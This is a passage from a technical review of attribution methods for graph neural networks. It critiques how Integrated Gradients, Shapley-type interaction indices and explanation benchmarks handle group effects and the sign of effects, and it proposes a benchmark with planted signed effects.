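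Sadric and colleagues picked the least stable load and the most stable inverter from each test grid. Inverters make up 84% of the neighbours of these loads, compared with 50% for all loads. Loads make up 77% of the neighbours of these inverters, compared with 51% for all inverters. In both groups, having more loads as neighbours goes with higher stability, so there is no sign of a reversal, at least among these extreme cases.

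The appendix includes separate charts of IG scores for loads and inverters, but the text doesn't give the numerical values or discuss whether any feature changes sign. Even separate averages would not show whether a symmetric feature changes sign, because its scores can cancel within each group.

### One node against the whole grid

Before turning to the fault data, Sadric and colleagues tested their methods on a standard grid with 39 nodes, where the physics is known exactly. They varied the loads and generators by up to 30% to create 1,000 samples, and trained a network to predict each node's active power:

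$$P_i=\sum_j V_iV_j\left(G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)+B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\right)$$

$V$ is the size of the voltage and $\theta$ is its angle. $G$ and $B$ describe the lines. The network received noisy values of $V$, $\theta$ and reactive power, which does not appear in the equation. It also received a dummy feature made by shuffling the reactive power values across samples.

At node 16, the IG scores fit the equation well. Voltage angle has by far the largest score, the dummy gets zero, and only the node and its direct neighbours contribute. However, reactive power ranks first when the scores are pooled over all nodes. Sadric and colleagues attribute this to the model using reactive power's correlation of 0.722 with active power.

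That is plausible. A correlation of 0.722 means that reactive power alone could explain about half the variance in active power. Because the measured angles are noisy, a good predictor should make some use of reactive power, whether or not it appears in the equation.

Pooling could also have pushed voltage angle down the ranking. Take two nodes joined by one line, with node A sending one unit of power to node B. For small angles and a line without losses, the equation reduces to $P_A=10(\theta_A-\theta_B)$ and $P_B=-P_A$ if the line has $B_{AB}=10$ and both voltages are 1. Let the angles be 0.05 and −0.05. These are the IG scores of a model that follows the equation perfectly, with a baseline of zero:

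| Feature | Score for $P_A=+1$ | Score for $P_B=-1$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle at A | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Angle at B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The angles determine everything, but their signed scores add up to zero. In a larger grid the scores nearly cancel, because the power that some nodes supply equals the power that others consume plus the losses in the lines. If the pooled chart adds signed scores, the feature that matters most in the physics will look less important than it is. The paper doesn't consider this possibility.

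The validation is also limited because it checks the location and importance of the scores but not their direction. The equation would allow such a check, since in an ordinary grid, raising a node's own voltage angle increases its active power and raising a neighbour's angle reduces it. Comparing the signs of the scores with these two effects would have shown whether the methods recover direction in a case where the answer is known.

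### What an engineer can take from the scores

Sadric and colleagues think the high score for reactive power accurately reflects what the model learned and is not a failure of the explanation method. Cancellation aside, this seems right, because the model was trained to predict active power and nothing discouraged it from using a correlated quantity.

However, a faithful account of the model may not suit someone who wants to understand the physics. If an engineer changed the reactive power entered at one node but kept the voltages the same, the predicted active power would probably change, although according to the equation it should not.

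The type labels raise a similar problem. Sadric and colleagues argue that the labels' dominance reflects real physics, since loads and inverters obey different equations. But the simulated faults also differ by type. All of them disturb the voltage, and those at inverters also disturb the frequency by up to 1 Hz in either direction. Inverters may therefore seem weaker partly because their test was harsher.

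The score for "is inverter" compares faults at different places in grids that all contain many grid-forming inverters. It can't show what would happen to a grid without them, so a negative score doesn't mean that a grid would be safer with fewer. Nauck and colleagues describe these inverters as increasingly important because they stabilise grids without conventional power plants.

Sadric and colleagues also used the network to search each of 150 test grids for the single line whose removal would most help the weakest node. The predicted stability of that node rose by about 45% on average. These gains are in the model's output, and the paper presents the line removals as candidates for physical simulation, which takes hours per grid. The simulator could also test the type labels by repeating the faults at inverters without the extra frequency disturbance, which would show how much of the difference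 between the two types remains.

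## Removing a group of nodes together

The score for "is inverter" could not show what would happen to a power grid without its inverters. To find out what the trained model predicts without them, an engineer has to remove all the inverters from the input together and check the new output. This second kind of group effect concerns the presence of the nodes, not their response to a feature, so removing every viburnum session from the pollinator survey would reveal nothing about how temperature affects viburnums.

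Adding up the attribution scores of the nodes in a group can give the wrong size, and even the wrong sign, for the effect of removing them together, however accurately each score is computed.

### What counts as removal

Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the nodes in $S$ are present, and $V$ the set of all nodes. The removal effect of a group $G$ is

$$v(V)-v(V\setminus G)$$

which is positive if the output falls when the group is removed.

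Methods differ in how they remove nodes. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) deletes the absent nodes along with their edges. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) keeps the nodes and edges but replaces the absent nodes' features with average values, because graph networks tend to perform poorly on isolated fragments. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) treats this choice as a modelling decision that defines what the scores explain.

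The choice matters for an output that is an average, such as connectivity. Suppose 10 of 100 sessions are at viburnums and have an average predicted link probability of 0.1, while the other 90 average 0.3. Connectivity is then 0.28. Deleting the viburnum sessions raises it to 0.30 even if no other prediction changes, because the average no longer includes them.

### Three nodes

A model with three nodes is enough to show how the shortcut fails.

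| Nodes present | None | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Node c contributes 2 by itself, but only 1 when a or b is present. A node's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the nodes can be added, and here there are six.

| Order | Change when a arrives | Change when b arrives | Change when c arrives |
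|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c, a, b | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| c, b, a | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Removing a and b together raises the output from 1 to 2, so the removal effect is −1. An analyst would expect the output to fall by 2/3, because the scores of a and b add up to 2/3.

Assigning scores differently wouldn't help. Removing only a or only b leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Correct scores for the two single removals would both be zero, so their sum would not equal the change of −1 from removing both.

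You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove a more general result of this kind. For certain functions built from products of on-off features, they derive a lower bound on the total error of any scheme that gives each feature one score, while a scheme that gives each product one score can have zero error. The bounds they compute grow exponentially with the number of features. However, the total covers every possible subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature, so the total error can grow while the average error per subset falls. For a single product of ten features that are all on, giving each feature a score of 0.2 leads to an average error of about 0.25 per deleted subset. With 40 features and scores of 0.05, the average is only about 0.13. In both cases, errors are still large for small groups. Removing one feature takes the output from 1 to 0, while its score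 would suggest a fall of 0.2 or 0.05.

Another approach treats the group as a single player. *groupShapley* (2021) does this and notes that the result generally differs from the sum of the individual Shapley values. In the example, the players are the pair ab and the node c. The pair adds 2 if it arrives first and −1 if it arrives second, so its value is 1/2. The Owen value, described in *Why Groups Matter* (2024), would then divide this between a and b, giving each 1/4. The 1/2 is a proper Shapley value for the group, but it differs from the removal effect, which is the −1 that the pair adds in the full network, because it also averages in the case where c is absent.

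### Terms for pairs

Interaction scores add a number for each pair of nodes. The starting point is the joint surplus of nodes $i$ and $j$ when the nodes in $T$ are already present:

$$\delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

With nothing else present, the surplus of a and c is $1-1-2+0=-2$, so together they produce two units less than they do separately. With b present, the surplus is $1-2-1+1=-1$.

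The second-order Shapley-Taylor index gives each single node the output it produces alone, minus the output with no nodes, and gives each pair a weighted sum of its surpluses:

$$\Phi_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq V\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\delta_{ij}(T)$$

For a and c, this is $\frac23\left(-2-\frac12\right)=-\frac53$. The pair b and c gets the same, and the pair a and b gets $+\frac13$. To estimate the effect of removing a and b, one adds up all terms that involve either of them:

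$$1+1+\tfrac13-\tfrac53-\tfrac53=-1$$

The sign and size are now right. The pair terms matter here because they capture how a and b each interfere with c, an effect that disappears when a and b are removed.

The exact match is partly luck, because only one node remains and the Shapley-Taylor index is exact for single nodes. The second-order k-SII, another index that Muschalik and colleagues describe, divides the interactions differently and gives −5/6. The Shapley-Taylor estimate can also be wrong when more nodes remain, because it spreads any interaction among three or more nodes over pairs. For example, removing only b leaves the output unchanged, but the terms that involve b add up to −1/3.

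### Only connected nodes cooperate

If the nodes in a set are not all connected in the graph through members of the set, the Myerson value replaces the set's output with the sum of the outputs of its connected pieces. Bui and colleagues combine this rule with the pair terms and call the result the Myerson-Taylor index. They use the rule because a model is never trained on such disconnected fragments, so its outputs for them may be meaningless.

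Suppose the three nodes form a chain a–b–c. Nodes a and c share no edge, so without b their joint output becomes $1+2=3$ instead of the 1 that the model returns. The other outputs stay the same.

| | Removing a and b | Removing b |
|---|---|---|
| True effect on the model's output | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of Shapley values | +2/3 | +1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | −1/3 |
| Sum of Myerson values | +1/3 | −1/3 |
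| Myerson-Taylor | −1 | −5/3 |

The Myerson values alone still have the wrong sign for the group. Adding the pair terms corrects the sign, but Myerson-Taylor does worst of all when b, the node that holds the chain together, is removed. Its value of −5/3 is wrong if the question is what happens when b is deleted and the model is rerun, because the output doesn't change. But it is quite close to the −2 that follows from treating a and c as separate networks. The same issue could well arise with power grids, where inverters are about half of the nodes and removing them all would probably split the grid into pieces.

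### A test of group estimates on images

Bui and colleagues tested how well these scores predict the effect of a group, but they used images instead of graphs. They divided 50 ImageNet photographs into 49 square patches each and explained the outputs of two pretrained classifiers, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For the Myerson methods, they treated the patches as a grid with neighbouring patches connected.

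Their measure, infidelity, is the average absolute difference between the estimated and actual change in output. "Presence" compares the group alone with an empty input. "Absence" compares the full image with the same image minus the group, so it corresponds to the removal effect. Lower infidelity is better in both cases.

| Method | ResNet50, presence | ResNet50, absence | ViT-B/16, presence | ViT-B/16, absence | Model calls |
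|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 18,000 |
| Myerson | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 13,000 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.062 | 0.105 | 57,000 |
| Myerson-Taylor | 0.056 | 0.108 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 19,000 |

The paper concludes that pair terms estimate group effects better than node scores do. This is true for ResNet50, although the improvement for absence is only about 12%. For the transformer, Myerson-Taylor nearly halves the error for presence, but both pair methods are worse than plain node scores for absence, where Shapley-Taylor's error is about 60% larger than Shapley's.

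Sampling noise is one possible reason. The methods estimate their scores from random samples, and the absence estimate adds up many of these scores. For a group of 10 patches out of 49, it includes 10 single terms and 435 pair terms, compared with 45 pair terms for presence and none for a sum of node scores. Interactions among three or more patches could also be responsible, as in the example of removing b.

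The measure ignores signs, so the results don't show how often a method predicted a fall when the output rose. An error of 0.1 is also hard to judge without knowing how much the output typically changed. The results may not carry over to graph networks, because an image classifier does not pass messages along a grid of patches.

### Exact interactions

The structure of a graph neural network can make it possible to compute all interactions exactly. Muschalik and colleagues do this with GraphSHAP-IQ, an algorithm based on Möbius terms. The Möbius term $m(S)$ is the part of the output that appears only when all nodes in $S$ are present. The output for any set of nodes is the sum of the terms for all its subsets.

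Adding up node scores fails because the Shapley value divides each of these terms equally among its members, but removing any one member eliminates the whole term.

| Nodes in the term | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius term | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley credit to a and b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Lost when a and b are removed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

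The two bottom rows differ only for terms that include nodes from both inside and outside the group. The sum of the group's Shapley values is therefore guaranteed to equal the effect of removing the group if its nodes don't interact with the rest of the network. Message passing makes this condition unlikely to hold in a graph network.

In general, $n$ nodes have $2^n$ Möbius terms. GraphSHAP-IQ needs far fewer model calls because a network with $\ell$ layers computes each node's final numbers from nodes at most $\ell$ steps away. If the model then combines these numbers linearly, a set of nodes can have a non-zero term only if it fits inside one such neighbourhood. With $N_i$ for the neighbourhood of node $i$, including the node itself, the number of model calls is at most

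$$\sum_i 2^{|N_i|}$$

For a molecule with 30 atoms, the algorithm needed 7,693 calls instead of about a billion. The advantage shrinks as layers are added. On a dataset of molecules with and without benzene rings, the algorithm reduced the number of calls by a factor of about 10,000 with one layer and 100 with three.

The requirement that both the node pooling and the output layer be linear is restrictive. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced the linear output layer with a small neural network, interactions appeared between atoms outside each other's neighbourhoods. The pollinator model also fails the requirement, because its decoder is not linear. Even with a linear decoder, its neighbourhoods would be far too large. The average insect taxon appears in about 660 sessions, so a session that recorded only one such taxon would require around $2^{660}$ calls.

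Heidari and Rabusseau avoid the restriction on architecture by fitting a simpler model to the network's outputs for a sample of node sets, then computing that model's interactions exactly. On molecules, as few as 50 calls to the network gave Shapley values with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones. But cosine similarity ignores scale, and a good fit on average doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any one group.

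The full set of Möbius terms gives the removal effect of every group, where "removal" means replacing the nodes' real features with average ones. But if the analyst already knows which group to remove, two model calls are enough, one with the group and one without it. Testing all 83 plant genera this way takes 84 calls, because they share the call with every group present. The interactions are more useful for finding which other nodes a group's effect depends on, as with the −2 for a and c in the example, or for finding important groups that nobody has named in advance.

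### Exact integrals

APEX, a framework from July 2026, makes a different quantity exact. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, designed it to compute Integrated Gradients without numerical error. Ordinary software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points between the baseline and the input. APEX uses a graph network called PolyGIN, whose layers contain only linear operations and the activation

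$$z+\theta z^2$$

where training adjusts $\theta$. Each of the $L$ blocks can at most double the degree of the polynomial, so the output has degree at most $2^L$ and its gradient along the path has degree at most $2^L-1$. A standard method, Gauss-Legendre quadrature, integrates such a polynomial exactly from $2^{L-1}$ well-chosen points. The models in the experiments had four blocks and needed eight.

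PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of a comparable standard network's on all five datasets, and slightly better on one, though it trained for longer on three of them. The guarantee does not cover models with ReLU activations, and it applies to a classifier's raw scores but not to its probabilities.

Feng and colleagues add up each node's exact feature scores and keep the sign, so a node can count for or against a prediction. In their main comparison, the nodes that APEX ranked highest affected the prediction more than those chosen by other methods. But ordinary Integrated Gradients with 50 points gave nearly identical results on the same PolyGIN models, so numerical error was apparently not much of a problem.

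It also isn't what goes wrong with groups. The three-node example can be written as a polynomial, with a switch for each node that goes from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

$$f=z_a+z_b+2z_c-2z_az_c-2z_bz_c+z_az_bz_c$$

Along the straight path from all switches at 0 to all at 1, the gradient for node a is $(1-t)^2$. Averaging this gradient at $t=0.25$, $0.5$, $0.75$ and $1$ gives a crude approximate score of 0.22. Two Gauss-Legendre points give exactly 1/3, which is also the Shapley value. Node b has the same gradient, so the exact method raises the group's total from 0.44 to 0.67, but the effect of removing the group is still −1.

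## Benchmarks that score location and rank but not direction

Most benchmarks for graph explanations mainly measure whether a method finds the right nodes or features, or ranks them well. A method could therefore do well on them even if it gave temperature the wrong sign for viburnums. One way to judge whether a benchmark is relevant to group-dependent effects is to ask whether a method would do worse on it if the sign of a feature's scores were reversed in one group.

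Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, presented GraphXAI, a library with an influential benchmark design. It generates artificial graphs whose node labels depend on small planted shapes. The correct answer and the explanation are both masks that mark each node, edge or feature as important (1) or unimportant (0). Neither mask has a sign, so the benchmark cannot test whether an explanation gets the direction of an effect right. Accuracy is the number of items marked in both masks divided by the number marked in at least one. Agarwal and colleagues also warned that a trained model may not rely on the planted answer, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' image network. Later benchmarks respond to this warning in different ways, but most do little to test direction.

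### Four patterns in gene networks

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted signals in artificial networks of 8 to 12 genes. Each gene had one feature, its activity. Background genes got random values with a standard deviation of 0.3. Signal genes got high values in one class of networks and low values in the other. A graph neural network then learned to tell the classes apart.

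The signal takes one of four patterns: a single gene (needle), a gene and its direct neighbours (hub), five connected genes with equal weights (pathway), or a chain of five genes with weights rising from 0.5 to 1.5 (cascade).

The study compares IG with three other methods. Saliency is the unsmoothed gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the network. GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the input enough to preserve the prediction. For each method, the table gives the percentages of total absolute attribution and of total positive attribution that fall on the signal genes, averaged over 20 test networks.

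| Pattern | IG, absolute | IG, positive | LRP, absolute | LRP, positive | Saliency, both | GNNExplainer, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Hub | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Higgins and colleagues conclude that IG and LRP are better at recovering signals spread over several genes. The results seem to support this, especially since saliency and GNNExplainer barely exceed 0.42, the share of attribution the five pathway genes would get if all 12 genes had equal scores.

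However, IG has an advantage unrelated to the model, because it multiplies slopes by values and signal genes have larger values. Suppose a model adds up the activity of all 12 genes, with the same slope for each, and the signal is ±0.9. Saliency then puts 0.42 of its attribution on the pathway and IG puts 0.73 there, both close to the published figures. This model would classify almost perfectly, because the signal adds up to 4.5 and the noise typically to about 1. Saliency would still score low, despite measuring the model's slopes correctly.

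The study also reports how often at least one signal gene is among the five with the largest absolute scores. In the pathway pattern, a random ranking achieves this 97% of the time, so even a perfect hit rate is only three percentage points above chance.

The positive share also reflects the sign of the attribution on background genes. IG and LRP have almost the same absolute share in the pathway pattern, but IG's positive share is much higher. If IG's scores for the signal genes are all positive, roughly 70% of its attribution on background genes is negative. For saliency and GNNExplainer, the two shares are identical in every pattern, which suggests that these methods never returned a negative score.

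The positive share doesn't test for opposite effects, because all the planted weights are positive. Planting a negative weight would not be enough to fix this. Suppose a model's output for the first class is $x_A+x_B$, where A and B are signal genes. In a network of that class, both genes have the value 2 and an IG score of +2. Now suppose the output is $x_A-x_B$, so that the first class has high values of A and low values of B. Gene B then has the value −2 and the slope −1, so its IG score is still +2. The positive share is 1 in both cases, although B's effect has reversed.

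A signed gradient would score A as +1 and B as −1 in the second model. If a faulty method swapped these signs, the positive share would still be 1, because all the positive attribution would be on B, which is also a signal gene.

Higgins and colleagues averaged absolute scores for each gene in real breast cancer data, so a gene that indicates cancer when it is very active looks the same as one that indicates cancer when it is inactive. One of the four genes they examined closely, ESR1, codes for an oestrogen receptor and is highly active in some breast cancers but not in others. Its effect could plausibly depend on the type of tumour, but an average of absolute scores over all samples can't show whether it does.

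In the same data, even location and rank give conflicting results. The average IG score for ESR1 and its direct neighbours is 10.7 times the average elsewhere, but the AUC for picking out these genes is 0.29. A few of them have very large scores that raise the average, but a typical one ranks below a typical gene elsewhere.

### Absolute values in class profiles

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, summarise which features a model uses for each class of nodes, such as which words it associates with papers on reinforcement learning. The groups here are the classes that the model predicts. For each class, GRAFT picks ten example nodes, starting with the most typical and repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. It computes IG with a baseline of zero and averages the absolute scores:

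$$\mu_{cj}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{e=1}^{10}\left|\mathrm{IG}_{ej}\right|$$

To test whether GRAFT can find a shortcut that a model has learned, Sahoo and Mishra added a feature that was present in 95% of the nodes of one class and 5% of all other nodes, then trained a new model. They did this for 11 combinations of dataset and model. The added feature ranked first in that class's profile in nine cases, second in one and third in one.

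This is good evidence that GRAFT can find a strong shortcut. It is weaker evidence that using the model adds value because, as the paper acknowledges, counting how often each feature occurs in the class would also find the shortcut.

The added feature also appeared in the profile of at least one other class in every test, and in 29 of 44 other-class profiles in total. The paper explains this as the model relying on the feature to some extent for those classes too. That is probably right, but the feature likely counts against those classes, and the profile doesn't show this. Suppose one of the ten examples for another class has the feature, with an IG score of −2. This alone adds 0.2 to the feature's average absolute score. Such nodes are rare, but GRAFT may well include them among the examples because it looks for nodes that are far apart.

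The loss of sign could also affect GRAFT's written summaries. GRAFT gives a language model the top 15 features of each class and asks it to describe what characterises the class, but the list doesn't indicate whether a word is typical of the class or evidence against it.

Sahoo and Mishra also state that the scores in a profile add up to the average difference between the model's output for the examples and its output for an all-zero input. Signed IG scores have this property, but absolute ones generally don't. If a node's scores are 3, 1 and −2, its output exceeds the baseline output by 2, while the absolute scores add up to 6. The two sums agree only if no score is negative. The paper assumes non-negative scores in a later result about the top features, arguing that important words support their class. But a word that is typical of one topic often counts against another, so the assumption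 is doubtful for a whole profile.

Reporting the signed average as well as the absolute one would help a lot here, because word features are never negative, so they avoid the cancellation that affects centred features.

### Rewards for a useful order

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, do without planted answers. They argue that an explanation should match the model's behaviour, whatever the model has learned. Their framework, published in July 2026, compares eight methods on ten tasks with about two million explanations. Besides running time, it measures three things:

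- Stability is the similarity between repeated explanations of the same prediction by the same model.
- Effective compactness is the number of inputs one has to change, in the order given by the explanation, before the predicted class changes or a numerical prediction moves past a threshold. Lower is better, and the count stops at 100.
- Pertinence is the share of steps at which changing inputs in this order lowers the output more than changing them in a random order. A random explanation gets about 0.5, or less if there are many ties.

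The framework includes node regression, where the model predicts a number for each node, as in the power-grid study. Most explanation benchmarks cover only classification. These are some of the results for node features:

| Method | Pertinence | Changes needed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.90 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| IG | 0.90 | 7.3 | 1.00 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 20.5 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 30.9 | 0.96 |
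| Saliency | 0.57 | 21.8 | 1.00 |

Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default because it does about as well as IG and is much faster. Input×Gradient is the same method as unsmoothed Grad×Input, which gave almost no information about direction in the planted-effect simulations.

The two findings are compatible. Pertinence depends on signs, because the order runs from the most positive score to the most negative, but it rewards the sign of a contribution. On the cool day in the pencil-and-paper model of viburnums, replacing the temperature with the average lowers the prediction. Grad×Input and IG therefore do well on pertinence, because their positive scores put temperature early in the order. Grad does badly because its score is negative, even though that score correctly describes the effect of a warmer day.

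Pertinence could also miss opposite effects among a node's neighbours. For each feature, the test takes the highest score among the neighbours, then changes the feature in all of them at once. If temperature scores +0.3 at one neighbour and −0.9 at another, the ranking uses +0.3. A method could reverse which neighbour has the positive score and which has the negative one, and the result would not change as long as the highest score stayed at 0.3.

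Averaging also hides errors in small groups. If pertinence is zero in a group with 5% of the nodes and 0.90 everywhere else, the overall figure is still 0.86. Reporting pertinence for each group separately would be an easy improvement, though the metric would still measure contributions.

### What disagreement shows

When no correct answer is available, researchers often check whether several methods agree. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Explainable Anti-Money Laundering*, Pousette and Rosendal (2024) did this for a graph network that flags suspicious accounts in simulated payment data. They compared GraphSVX with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Each account has 31 features, such as its total and median payment amounts.

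Most pairs of methods had a "sign agreement" of 40% to 50% for their ten most important features. The measure counts a feature only if both methods list it and give it the same sign, so features that appear in only one list also lower the score. The lists overlapped by only about 40% to 60%. If two lists share five of their ten features and four or five of these have matching signs, the score is 40% or 50%, but the methods mostly agree about direction and disagree about which features matter. Two random lists with random signs would score about 16%.

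Some of the disagreement about features is expected because many of the 31 are closely related. For example, one method may credit the total amount received and another the average.

The exception is SHAP and GraphSVX, whose sign agreement was 10 to 20 points lower than that of the other pairs, even though their lists overlapped about as much. They probably gave opposite signs to many of the features they shared, which is surprising because both methods estimate Shapley values. The thesis points out that its version of SHAP changes a feature for the account and its neighbours together, while GraphSVX changes it for the account alone. Both signs could then be correct, for example if high turnover makes an account look suspicious but high turnover among its neighbours makes it look normal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the thesis's version of LIME also changes the neighbours,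 and it agreed with GraphSVX on sign more often than SHAP did.

Pousette and Rosendal tried to settle which method was right by simulating the same accounts with and without money laundering and treating the features that changed most as the correct answer. The results were inconclusive. Even a clear result would have described only how the data differed, and the model may have used only part of that difference.

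Even if the methods had agreed, their signs could still have been wrong. In the simulations where each feature had one effect, three methods gave nearly every feature a positive sign, and half of those signs were wrong.

Explanations also vary between models that predict equally well. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GNNs to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs, where links join random pairs of nodes, from Barabási–Albert graphs, where new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, which creates a few hubs. All the models were 100% accurate, but the importance that GNNExplainer gave to each feature changed with the type of GNN, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. The number of links per node was often not the top feature, although it is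 the main theoretical difference between the two kinds of graph.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov take this variation as a reason to distrust GNNExplainer, but it may come largely from the models. Each new random seed in training produces a new model, and Nerini and colleagues found that repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the same model gave nearly the same feature scores, with a stability of 0.96 to 0.97. Even with stable scores, GNNExplainer couldn't show a reversed effect, because its scores range from 0 to 1 and have no sign.

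The theoretical expectation is also questionable. One of the four input features was the core number, the largest $k$ for which a node belongs to a subgraph in which every node has at least $k$ links. In a Barabási–Albert graph that grows by three links per node, almost every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links, core numbers vary and many are 4. A model could separate the two kinds of graph by this feature alone, so an explanation that ranks it above the number of links might be correct.

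IG always gives the same result for a given model, but its rankings change when the model is retrained. For a graph attention network on the CiteSeer citation data, Sahoo and Mishra found that the top-20 lists from two random seeds typically had only about four features in common. Rankings that agree across seeds can still be useless. For one type of model on the Squirrel dataset, the lists matched perfectly, but the model's accuracy with only those features was 0.20, the same as guessing among five classes.

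### A table of signs to recover

A benchmark for group-dependent effects should start with a table of planted effects, one for each group and feature. Node regression is a convenient setting, because the model then doesn't receive the answer as an input, as it did when the links were both input and target. Let $g(i)$ be the group of node $i$, which the model receives as a label, and let

$$u_i=\sum_j\beta_{g(i),j}\,x_{ij},\qquad y_i=u_i+\tfrac12\,\overline{u}_{N(i)}+\text{noise}$$

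where $\overline{u}_{N(i)}$ is the average of $u$ over the neighbours of $i$. The second term gives the model a reason to use the graph. If all nodes have the same number of links, raising feature $j$ by one unit at one node of group $k$ changes the sum of all outcomes by $1.5\,\beta_{kj}$, so the correct size is known as well as the sign. A small version could use these values of $\beta$:

| Feature | Group A | Group B |
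|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | +2 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | +2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 |
| 7 (noise) | 0 | 0 |

The table has five positive and five negative effects. A method that gives each feature the same sign in both groups can get eight of the ten right, for a balanced sign accuracy of 0.80, without detecting any difference between the groups. The benchmark should therefore report features 3 and 4 separately and count how often a method gets the sign right in both groups. A method with one sign per feature would score zero, and random signs would score 25%.

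Feature averages should differ between groups, and these differences should be unrelated to the planted signs. Otherwise a method could get the signs right just by detecting whether a group's values are above or below the baseline, which may be what happened with the early-flowering viburnums. Some groups should also be small, since real surveys have rare categories.

After training, the tester needs to check what the model has learned. For each group and feature, the tester raises the feature slightly in that group, reruns the model and records the change in the summed predictions per node. If the planted effect is +3.0 and the model's response is +2.7, the model has learned the effect. If the response is −0.1, the model hasn't learned it, so an attribution score near zero is faithful and the error lies in the model. Repeating this for single nodes shows whether wrong group scores come from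 wrong node scores or from averaging. The known equation in the power-grid validation would have allowed a similar check of signs, but the validation tested only location and importance.

A benchmark needs to score the sign and size of an effect separately. The next table shows two hypothetical attribution methods applied to features 3 and 4, assuming the model has learned the planted effects exactly.

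| | Feature 3, A | Feature 3, B | Feature 4, A | Feature 4, B | Correct signs | Size relative to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's response | +3.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | | |
| Method P | +1.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | +0.75 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Method Q | +3.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2 of 4 | 1.0 |

A benchmark that ranks absolute scores would give both methods full marks. Separate marks for direction and size would show that P is reliable for direction but understates every effect by half, and that Q measures size well but can't distinguish the groups. A method can be marked for size only if its scores are in units of output per unit of the feature. Grad scores already are. IG scores would first need Anakok's regression, fitted separately in each group.

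The benchmark also needs a control in which every feature has the same effect in both groups, but the groups differ in their average feature values and numbers of links. A method that reports opposite signs for the two groups in this control is responding to something other than the feature's effect. A second control could use a network with weights set by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did for images, so that wrong attributions can't result from failed training.

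Finally, the tester should train many models on separately generated data and treat each model as one observation, because all the scores from one model share its errors. If a method gets the sign right half the time, the standard error of its share of correct signs for a single group and feature is about 0.09 with 30 models, so a result of 0.60 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 models, the standard error falls to about 0.035.

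## Measuring a group's effect by changing its features and rerunning the model

The benchmark proposed above checks a trained model by raising a feature in one group and recording how the predictions change. An analyst can run the same test on real data, since it needs a trained model but no planted effects. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, gives a good reason to prefer this seemingly crude test to a score with a mathematical theory behind it when the question is about direction.

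### What a score leaves open

The theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

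The main theorem also assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the small interval around the feature's value that the user is asking about. It requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to include functions that take any shape inside the interval and continue piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the score can be guaranteed to tell a rising model from a falling one better than random guessing. Two single-feature models, with input $x=1$ and baseline 0, show why.

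$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=\begin{cases}1.5x & \text{if } x\le 0.8\\ 2-x & \text{if } x>0.8\end{cases}$$

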